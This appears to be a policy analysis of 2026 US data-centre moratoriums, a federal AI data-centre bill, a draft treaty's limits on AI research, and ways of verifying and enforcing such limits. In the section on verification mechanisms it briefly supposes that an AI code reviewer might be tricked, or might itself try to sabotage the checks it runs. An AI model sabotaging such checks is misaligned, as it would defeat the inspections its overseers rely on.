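Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's order on 14 July 2026. It pauses discretionary state environmental permits, the kind officials may refuse, for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until the state finishes reviewing the industry's effects, which Hochul expects to take about a year, though the order sets no deadline. Developers whose applications were already complete can go ahead, and so can those who need only local approval. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* notes that some projects may also avoid the pause by qualifying for routine state permits that involve no discretion.

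A 50-megawatt data centre can run about 35,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in 20 hours, so the threshold seems too high for a policy meant to limit AI training. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a 20-megawatt limit, but Hochul had not signed it when she issued her order. Maine's legislature passed a 20-megawatt moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

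On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid, covering its ownership, finances, power, water and effects on its neighbours. Large users had asked to connect 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of this was for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, postponed its first group study of large users and stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

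Even this simple rule was hard to apply. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that in October campaigners noticed some construction permits were still going through. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made applicants file on paper.

Texas had ended only its environmental pause when many people heard in November that it had lifted its freeze on 1,800 projects, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The article found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT was approving connections again. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December. A week before that date, the developers of only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, who defeated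 Abbott in the election, has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January.

### The federal bill

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. She introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). The bill is separate from the superintelligence bill that Sanders introduced in September.

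Under the U.S. Senate text, a site is an AI data centre if it meets either of two definitions. The first covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. The second covers any site of more than 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. Neighbouring sites under common control count as one, so a company could not escape the limit by putting up several small buildings side by side.

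The bill would stop companies from upgrading existing AI data centres as well as building new ones. This makes it much stricter than New York's order, because an owner might not be able to replace old chips with better ones. It is unclear whether replacing a broken chip with an identical one would count as an upgrade.

There is no end date. Congress would first have to pass laws ensuring, among other things, that:

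- the government approves AI products before companies release them;
- workers share in the economic gains;
- new data centres do not raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or receive subsidies;
- the communities affected can reject a project.

One of these laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium is over. It is hard to see how a law could ensure that a data centre using as much electricity as a town never affects anyone's electricity bill. In practice, the moratorium would last until Congress chose to end it.

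The bill also bans exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, which now probably means every country. American companies that make AI chips would have few places to send them, at home or abroad, so the bill would come close to halting the growth in AI computing that depends on American chips. Its enforcement powers are mild by comparison, with no fines or prison terms, though the Secretary of Energy could demand documents, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

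### Telling AI from other computing

Data centres also hold bank records, hospital files, websites and scientific computers. The federal bill's equipment test separates most of these from AI because AI chips run hot. An ordinary rack of servers or disk drives usually draws well under 20 kilowatts, and fans can cool it. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling.

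The test does not distinguish AI data centres from scientific supercomputers, which also produce a lot of heat. El Capitan, for example, uses about 30 megawatts and liquid cooling. Its owners could keep running it, but because the bill has no exemption for research, they could not build a successor during the moratorium, even one not used for AI.

New York's order has the opposite problem, because its definition of a data centre does not depend on AI. It covers buildings that house equipment for storing, processing or distributing data, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). It exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, as well as Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that runs AI computers for university researchers. The order could therefore block a data storage facility while letting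 the state build an AI supercomputer. The Texas audit also covers AI, cloud storage and cryptocurrency mining alike, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

The table applies three of these rules to new buildings. The 25-megawatt cap is the kind that several Ohio towns adopted in November.

| New facility | Federal bill | New York order | 25-megawatt cap |
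|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot training, 60 MW | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Chatbot training, 15 MW | Covered if "at scale" | Not covered | Not covered |
| File storage in air-cooled, low-power racks, 60 MW | Not covered unless it also runs AI at scale | Covered | Covered |
| Liquid-cooled climate supercomputer, 30 MW | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| University AI research computer, 60 MW | Covered | Exempt | Probably covered |

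For anyone who wants to stop advanced AI, the most important gap in a megawatt limit is the 15-megawatt training centre, which could hold about 10,000 H100s and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in roughly three days. Megawatts are a poor measure of what the computers can do, but a limit in megawatts makes sense if the worry is strain on the grid, which is the same whatever the computers are used for.

A rule based on water use is even worse for this purpose. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026). A developer could comply by installing a cooling system that reuses its water, no matter how many chips the building held.

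### The ballot measures of November 2026

News reports often say that voters passed about 33 of about 45 local measures on 3 November. These numbers come from a tracking website, Data Centers on the Ballot. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* published them early the next morning, before the count was complete. At that point, another six restrictive measures were on course to pass, five places had posted no results, and one had voted the other way. The early figures therefore do not show that a quarter of the measures failed.

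The fullest count is the later one in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, where National Law Review reports that voters in ten states favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 measures. The one exception in November was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before large industrial projects are approved. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites Ballotpedia's figure of 46 restrictive results out of 47, which covers votes throughout the year.

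About half the measures were in Ohio. In Sunbury, where Amazon had planned a $2 billion data centre, more than 78% voted to ban any larger than 25 megawatts, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. In the village of Granville, more than 82% voted to ban all data centres. Other measures were much milder, such as the 180-day pauses approved by several towns in Maine. Campaigners also want a statewide 25-megawatt limit in Ohio, but they have postponed that vote until 2027, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

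In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted only 265,967 votes on the local measures, 77% of them for restrictions. The towns were not a fair sample of the country, because residents often forced these votes themselves, sometimes after a company had proposed a data centre nearby. But national polls suggest that opposition extends beyond these towns. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), which opposes the moratorium, cites a Gallup poll from March in which 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities.

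### What people were voting about

The best evidence on why people oppose data centres comes from Ohio. In October, Ohio Northern University found that 55% of adults in the state opposed data centres in their communities. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) quotes Keith Durkin, who directs the university's public policy institute, as saying that people in cities, suburbs and farming areas were equally worried about electricity bills and the grid. Pollution is another reason, particularly in Memphis, where Black-led groups have campaigned against Musk's xAI data centre. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national opposition to that campaign.

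Some people want to stop data centre construction partly because of AI itself. The federal bill's opening section quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and Ocasio-Cortez cites surveillance and sexual deepfakes as well as utility bills. But Abbott and Hochul both support AI. Abbott's letter ordering the Texas audit praised the jobs and economic opportunity that come from leading in technological innovation.

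An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. The poll does not measure how many wanted less AI, because the question combined the two subjects and voters who wanted more AI could give the same answer. Votes on local measures do not measure this either. A daily chatbot user could vote to keep a noisy data centre out of town, and someone who feared superintelligence could vote against a cap that would only move the data centre elsewhere. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) rightly treats these votes as decisions about permits and costs.

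Campaigners for an AI ban could lose many of these allies if new rules kept household bills down, even though the danger from AI would be the same. Texas regulators have proposed a standard contract under which a data centre would pay the full cost of its connection equipment. New York is considering a grid improvement fund that developers would pay into.

### Whether construction moves elsewhere

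Supporters of a pause, including New York Assembly member Anna Kelles in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, say it gives governments time to study the combined effect of many data centres before approving more. This is a good argument when applied to the electricity grid, because a power line that can serve one new data centre may not be able to serve ten.

Some local officials think their communities need data centres. Julie Casteen, the city manager of Coweta, Oklahoma, expects planned data centres to bring the schools much-needed money, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026). But states often give up tax revenue to attract the industry. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres has reached about $1.9 billion, and the state Senate has proposed ending it.

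The industry's main argument is that companies will build elsewhere. Data centre operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment out of the state (*New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium*, 2026). Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns that the investment could go overseas (Higgins, *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*).

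These predictions are plausible, but there is little evidence yet for or against them. New York's pause was less than five months old at the start of December, and large data centres take years to plan and build. Lists of proposed projects are also a poor guide, because many will never be built. The chairman of the Texas utility commission said in June that much of the demand in the state's queue would not materialise. If a developer drops a New York project and announces one in Ohio, it may be impossible to tell whether the moratorium was the reason.

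About 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's region, and a data centre with its own power station may not need ERCOT. The day after Abbott's order, lawyers suggested that developers in a hurry consider ways around the grid queue, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that regulators gave SpaceX an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre at its Starbase site soon after the environmental pause ended. That pause seems to have delayed the project by weeks at most.

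Driving a developer elsewhere helps a town worried about noise, but not someone worried about superintelligence, because a model trained in Ohio is as dangerous as one trained in New York. Even if no developers moved, New York's moratorium would have a small effect on the national total, since developers there had asked for about 12 gigawatts, less than 3% of what data centres had requested in Texas. A national moratorium would prevent developers from moving to another state, and the export ban in the federal bill would make it harder to build abroad with American chips, but neither would stop a Chinese company from building a data centre with Huawei chips.

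## Restricting research and publication

If governments stopped companies from getting more computing power, researchers could still find ways to do more with existing chips. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but their draft treaty includes restrictions because they think a limit on training would fail without them.

They fear that better methods, arriving gradually or suddenly, could let people train dangerous models on home computers. Someone might also build an AI that does not use deep learning and needs so few chips that the treaty's other limits would not affect it. Their evidence that much better methods exist is that people learn from far less data than AI models do. This shows that such methods are possible, but not that anyone is close to finding them.

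Experiments with new methods often need too few chips for inspectors to notice. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations in total. At the speed the treaty drafters estimate, sixteen H100s, the most the draft leaves unmonitored, could perform that many operations in less than a day. Researchers would still need far more computing power to check that a method works in a large model.

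### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the draft covers research that "would materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities or dramatically reduce the computing it needs;
- methods of training a model across many unmonitored sites, or of getting around the compute thresholds;
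- advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The chip restrictions are partly meant to help inspectors. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work, which makes it easier to hide.

Research on a particular application would stay lawful as long as it did not advance general abilities. The draft encourages such work in areas such as drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

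Officials would sort restricted research into two classes. Researchers could continue "controlled" research if they let their government and the treaty's technical body review it. Governments would have to prevent "prohibited" research and stop anyone from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. A professor could not, for example, explain a prohibited method in a lecture. The draft has no test for which class a project belongs in.

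The Research Controls division of the technical body, in which every member country would have a representative, would make that decision. The division could also change the list of restricted research. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the list immediately for 30 days, as with the compute thresholds. The normal procedure is less clear. Article VIII refers to Article III for it, but Article III doesn't include Article VIII in its list of articles whose details the technical body may propose to change. This looks like a drafting mistake.

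The list could grow a great deal. The drafters' notes mention consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, AI modelled on the brain, genetic algorithms (which breed programs by trial and error) and even the older kind of AI that follows hand-written rules. The notes also call for prohibiting all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train, without the article's qualifiers "significantly" and "dramatically". They also cover new methods for running a model, whereas the article mentions only methods for training one.

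A version of the treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, is already broader. That version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, restricts even small improvements in the capabilities or efficiency of frontier AI, along with all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It has no exemption for particular applications. A council of 15 countries would oversee the list and settle disagreements by majority vote, so the United States and China could both be outvoted.

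The drafters know that Article VIII is unfinished. When Scher and colleagues announced the treaty online in November 2025, a reader summed up this part as a committee that decides what counts as research towards human-level AI and then bans it. The reader asked for a better category and suggested several, such as any system that still works well after other researchers copy it into a different field. One of the drafters replied that "we don't have good answers" about the details, and hoped to spend a couple of months on them. Seven months later, Scher treated which research to restrict as outside the scope of his paper on verification.

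The reader's copying test would cover the most important methods in AI, but it would also cover ordinary statistics, because a method for fitting a line to data works equally well in medicine and economics.

### Sorting five projects

The table applies both versions of Article VIII to five projects.

| Project | Draft treaty | Website version | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new training method for language models | Restricted if the gain is large | Restricted | Whether small gains add up |
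| A protein model | Lawful | Lawful unless its methods also improve frontier models | What happens if the method turns out to be general |
| A more efficient AI chip | Restricted | Restricted | Whether this includes chips for phones and games |
| A proof about learning theory | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Whether officials must consider later uses |
| A safety study that needs a frontier model | Lawful with an existing model | Lawful with an existing model | Whether safety methods that also improve a model are lawful |

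A method that cut the computing needed to train a language model tenfold would clearly fall under the draft. A 5% cut probably would not count as dramatic, but fourteen such cuts in a row would halve the computing. The draft has no rule for counting small improvements together, although much of the progress in AI comes from them.

The protein team could continue its work, within the limits on training. But, as Russell warned, a method invented for one purpose may work for many others. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate between languages. Officials applying this draft might well have approved the work as research on a particular application. A year later OpenAI used the transformer for the first GPT model. Article IX would require each country to have a secure system for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries.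 The draft does not specify whether the protein team could keep using a discovery like this if it made one.

The chip designer would have more trouble, because the clause on chip design does not require the improvement to be large. The treaty's definition of AI chips includes graphics processors and neural processing units, the small AI circuits in many phones and laptops. A company could argue, probably correctly, that a better phone chip does not materially advance anyone towards superintelligence. The clause on manufacturing would be harder to avoid, because TSMC makes phone processors and AI chips with many of the same techniques, and a better technique for one usually helps the other. If officials applied this clause strictly, they would stop much of the progress in consumer electronics and scientific computers as well as in AI. That would be hard to reconcile with the drafters' hope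 of causing almost no damage outside AI.

Theoretical research on machine learning sometimes leads to better methods, even though a proof of, say, how many examples a program needs to learn from is not itself a working system. Greg Yang and colleagues developed a mathematical account of very large neural networks, and in 2022 they used it to show how developers could save a lot of computing by tuning a small model and transferring the settings to a large one. To restrict the early proofs on these grounds, a reviewer would have had to foresee this use. The draft restricts research that "would" improve training, and it is unclear how likely an improvement has to be.

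The safety study matters most to the treaty's purpose, since the drafters want to keep the halt in place until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems. A researcher could examine an existing frontier model, or retrain it within the limit on post-training. Training a new one above 10²⁴ FLOP would need a special exemption, which safety evaluations could qualify for.

Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, and safety methods often make models more useful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who worried about AI safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind people prefer. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Officials would have to decide whether to approve new methods like this one. If they refused too often,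 they would slow the alignment research that is supposed to end the halt.

### How many people have the skills

Article IX would require each country to set up or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers in fields close to the restricted ones, explain the rules to them and penalise those who break them. To reassure other countries, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in organisations that formerly developed AI. Governments would also keep track of the relevant researchers' workplaces and whereabouts.

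Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. They made several rough counts:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People the head of an Amazon AI laboratory would trust to develop a frontier model | Under 150 |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
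| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Several million to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 comes from the credits on six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, which add up to 2,708 names. The drafters roughly doubled this to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish their credits. They acknowledge that the hardware figure is much too high for this purpose, because it includes everyone at Samsung and Huawei.

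If the number of people to interview is 30,000, the interviews would be easy to staff. An official who spends a day on each interview works 200 days a year, so 150 officials could interview everyone annually. Interviewing 70,000 people would take 350 officials, which is still a small agency, and interviewing ten million would take 50,000.

The estimate is reasonable for people who have worked on frontier models, but it has three weaknesses as a count of people who might break the rules. First, it is out of date. If AI laboratories' staff kept growing by 140% a year, 5,000 people in 2025 would become 12,000 in 2026 and nearly 29,000 in 2027. A halt would stop most of this growth, but people already trained would keep their skills.

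Second, running a frontier project takes different skills from coming up with a good idea. The estimate of 150 covers people fit to manage enormous amounts of computing. Looking for a better training method takes a good knowledge of machine learning and a few chips. Many of the 70,000 conference-goers have both, and so do some people who have never attended a conference.

The third weakness is that AI may do the research itself. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. METR's finding that AI had already sped up Anthropic's progress makes this more plausible. If a model can do the research, a group that lacks skilled people can run many copies of it instead, and no one can interview every copy. However, constant surveillance of AI systems would draw far fewer objections than constant surveillance of scientists.

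Most researchers would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce the effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. When efficiency improves threefold each year, a tenfold gain takes about two years. If progress fell in proportion to effort, the same gain would take about 21 years with 10% of the effort and about 210 years with 1%. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, because researchers now duplicate much of one another's work and those who remained would try the most promising ideas first. Even so, a ban that stopped only law-abiding researchers could delay progress considerably.

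### Scher's 28 ways to check

Scher's paper lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check whether others are obeying a ban on research. The violators he considers are a government with a secret project, a known AI company, and a small group of academics or enthusiasts. He sorts the mechanisms by what they target. He says five of them would make violations less likely but do not verify anything in the usual sense.

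Eight of Scher's mechanisms are for finding secret projects, and he ranks whistleblowers first. A government or international body would offer people a safe, anonymous way to report a hidden laboratory, and might pay them. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants from a repressive country would also need asylum for themselves and their families. Governments could set this up immediately, and it would intrude on very few people. But it works only if someone inside the project is willing to talk, and a government hiding a project can choose loyal staff and threaten them.

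Twelve mechanisms are for organisations that have declared themselves to the authorities, such as former frontier developers that now only run old models. Scher puts automatic code review first. An AI system would read the organisation's programs and research notes and report only signs of forbidden work, so that inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the organisation submitted all its code, that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI, and that the AI was not itself trying to sabotage the checks. False alarms would also take up time. If 5,000 researchers each made five changes a day and the system wrongly flagged 1% of those changes, people would have to examine 250 harmless changes every day.

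Five mechanisms involve monitoring the chips in declared data centres. For example, inspectors could review the code for each training run to see whether it used any new method. This would make secret research less useful, because a group that invented something on a few hidden chips could not use it in a large run on monitored chips without revealing it. The check would not help if the group also had a large hidden data centre.

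The last three are meant to keep dangerous tools and knowledge from spreading. One is to prevent developers from building models that can do AI research. Scher suggests that a treaty might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a certain level on tests of research ability. By comparison, Meta reported that code made up about 17% of the data for Llama 3. But under this rule, a model trained on 2.4 trillion tokens could still be trained on 120 billion tokens of code. Scher also notes that testers cannot yet establish the full extent of a model's abilities, so a low score would not prove that the model was safe.

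Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify a ban on research, but he thinks governments could easily begin with whistleblowers, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees. Most of the methods that rely on monitoring chips need much more research. He thinks hidden data centres are the hardest problem, especially once AI can do the research, because a violator would then need only chips. He also warns that governments could use these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Employee monitoring software and lie detectors would be particularly open to abuse. The CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that such tests reliably identify liars.

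### Free speech and academic freedom

In the United States, a ban on research would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing something or make them get permission first. A treaty could not remove these limits, since the Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty cannot override the Constitution's protections.

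The best-known case about software is *Bernstein v. United States*. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he did, because export law treated encryption software as a munition. He sued in 1995 and won in the district court. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the licensing rules were a prior restraint on speech. It found the rules invalid because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper court review.

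The case did not establish that code is speech, though people often cite it as proof. The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision a few months later so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. In 2001 a third court accepted this but still let a judge forbid a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the program performed a function as well as expressing ideas.

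The panel's reasoning would be a serious problem for Article VIII. If researchers had to submit papers for review before publishing, as one of Scher's mechanisms proposes, an American court would probably want a short deadline and a quick way to appeal. The draft provides neither, and the final decision would belong to international officials whom American courts do not supervise.

The government would have a stronger case if it could show that publication might lead to a catastrophe. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice, even if the help consisted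 only of speech. But the court stressed that people remained free to speak independently of those groups, whereas Article VIII would restrict researchers who publish on their own.

Congress would therefore find it easier to defend in court a ban on certain experiments, and an end to their funding, than a ban on papers and lectures. Running a training program on a thousand chips is mostly conduct rather than speech, and the government has no general duty to pay for research. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries begin with controls on funding and publication. In the United States, funding would be much easier to control than publication, though AI companies rely mainly on private money. MIRI studied these risks in a separate 2025 paper on constitutional law, which also covers administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment.

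Other countries protect research directly. Germany's constitution declares research and teaching free and gives legislators no express power to limit them, so a restriction has to protect something else of constitutional importance, such as life or health. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified organisms, including rules that affected researchers, partly because the organisms' long-term effects were uncertain. A German government could make a similar argument about AI. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects scientific research and academic freedom, but allows proportionate limits.

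British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so if Parliament passed ControlAI's draft, they could not block its rule on automated research. China's constitution includes a right to freedom of scientific research, but Chinese courts cannot overturn legislation for violating it. The same treaty could therefore restrict scientists in China while leaving American scientists free to publish, which would give China a reason to refuse it.

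### Three earlier restrictions

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the drafters' main precedent for controlling ideas. It covers information about making nuclear weapons, producing the material for them and using that material to generate power. Such information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government, and it stays secret unless officials release it. Congress relaxed the rules in 1954 so that companies could build nuclear power stations, but the basic system is still in force.

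The law did not stop other countries from building the bomb. The Soviet Union, helped by wartime spies, tested one in 1949, and Britain, France and China had done so by 1964. That year an American weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and in less than three years they had a credible design. Secrecy probably delayed other countries by hiding the engineering details, but the shortage of plutonium and enriched uranium was a more lasting obstacle. An AI treaty would similarly have to rely more on controlling chips than on keeping methods secret, especially since companies and universities have already published so many methods.

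Biologists restricted their own research in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, they all did. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced this pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments and still forbade the most dangerous ones. The US government made similar rules a condition of its research grants in 1976, then began relaxing them within a few years because the feared accidents had not happened.

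Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept restrictions voluntarily. Asilomar supports that, but the biologists gave up a small part of their work for seven months, and most of them depended on government grants. AI researchers would have to give up the central aim of their field, perhaps for decades. Scher has pointed out that large private companies do most AI development, that many people do not yet see it as dangerous, and that the same abilities make AI both more useful and more dangerous.

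The controls on cryptography are the closest parallel, because they also applied to mathematics and software. During the Cold War, the United States classed encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. The rules did not forbid research or domestic use, but officials sometimes applied them to publication, as in Bernstein's case. The government moved most commercial encryption to a less strict system in 1996 and dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000.

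The controls did not stop the ideas from spreading. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the principle of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. British intelligence had discovered it several years earlier and kept it secret, but the Americans found it independently. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that gave ordinary people strong encryption, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. His supporters later exported the source code as printed books, which the rules did not cover, and people in Europe scanned the pages.

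Companies complied much more than individuals did. They sold foreign customers deliberately weak encryption, often with keys so short that an attacker with enough computers could try every one. A ban on AI research might follow a similar pattern, with large companies complying and the ideas spreading anyway. The ban could still prevent superintelligence as long as nobody can use the ideas without a large company's chips.

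The cryptography rules also caused harm long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the weak encryption that companies had built for export in the 1990s, and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

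## Keeping a ban in force across countries and over time

If one country stops developing advanced AI and its rivals do not, the rivals may build a dangerous system anyway. Even a government that fears superintelligence therefore has a reason to continue until the others agree to stop. An agreement would remove that reason only if each side could trust the others to keep to it, possibly for decades.

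### How long a lead lasts

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to do so.

Other estimates of the American lead are similar or slightly longer. In early 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's performance was close to that of American models seven to ten months older. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. By November 2026, Amodei thought the lead was usually no more than six to 12 months, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic campaigns for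 tighter controls on chip exports, so Amodei has a reason to describe the race as close, but Epoch AI's figure supports him. All these comparisons rely mainly on released models, and companies may have better unreleased ones.

A Chinese company would need six months to reach the level at which the Americans had stopped. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much longer it would need to build superintelligence. It would also have to do the rest of the work with fewer chips. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published in May 2026, describes democracies with a substantial lead in computing power but Chinese laboratories "not far behind" in model intelligence.

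One reason may be that Chinese companies learn from American ones. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate that Chinese laboratories distil American models to make up for their lack of computing power. If American companies stopped, there would be no newer American models to imitate. In *America First*, the newsletter writer mtslive similarly thinks that slowing American laboratories would probably slow open models elsewhere.

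An American halt would therefore probably delay superintelligence by more than six months. But it would give China the lead, which few American politicians would accept. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks that the American advantage is larger than Amodei says, particularly in the ability to advance the state of the art, and large enough to allow reasonable precautions. His argument supports a short delay better than a halt lasting decades.

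### A coalition led by the two rivals

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to stop together and bring in all other countries. The two would be the first members of an executive council, which could admit other powerful countries later. Countries that joined the ban would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Keeping the council small would speed up decisions but let two governments decide what AI everyone else may build. India or France might refuse to join for that reason alone.

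The next step is inspection, because each side will assume the other is hiding chips. Inspectors could leak commercial secrets, and the most suspicious buildings would be the hardest to enter. Barnett points out that governments may have many AI chips in military data centres and refuse to show them to a rival. An honest government protecting its missile plans would then look the same as one hiding an AI project. Evidence gathered from outside, such as power use, could reduce the suspicion.

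If a country broke the rules openly, the coalition would begin with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. These may be too slow. The United Nations began imposing nuclear sanctions on Iran in 2006, nine years before Iran agreed to the 2015 nuclear deal. If a country expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and ran the chips at 40% of top speed, it could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the estimated size of Grok 4's training run, in about five months. With a million H100s, it would take about two weeks.

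Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and write that if governments destroyed the existing chips and closed the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, leaving the others plenty of time to respond. They chose to leave the chips in use because people would lose too much without them. This makes the treaty easier to accept, but its members might have only weeks to act.

As a last resort, coalition members could disrupt the violator's project by sabotage or, in an extreme case, military force. This could start a war, possibly over a violation that never happened. The threat is least credible against the United States and China, the countries most able to build superintelligence, because both have nuclear weapons. Using force can also disrupt inspections. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international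 inspectors, who could no longer account for its enriched uranium.

Barnett expects that leaders who are worried enough to stop their own AI projects will also be worried enough to stop other people's. That is plausible for the leaders who sign the treaty, but their successors may be less worried, especially if the treaty has worked and nothing terrible has happened.

### What earlier agreements suggest

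Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has argued that states hold back from technologies more often than people think. In a 2019 article on military AI, he drew lessons from nuclear weapons, including that arms races can be slowed or avoided and that small groups of experts have helped do this. *Paths Untaken* (2022) covers technological restraint more widely. Restraint is easy to overlook because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace. Maas's work is good evidence against the view that every possible technology is inevitable. But most cases of restraint concern a particular weapon or project, and few involve anything as profitable as AI.

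Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is the most encouraging case. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without the bomb accept inspections and get help with nuclear power in return. American military protection gave many of them less reason to want a bomb, and plants for enriching uranium are expensive and hard to hide.

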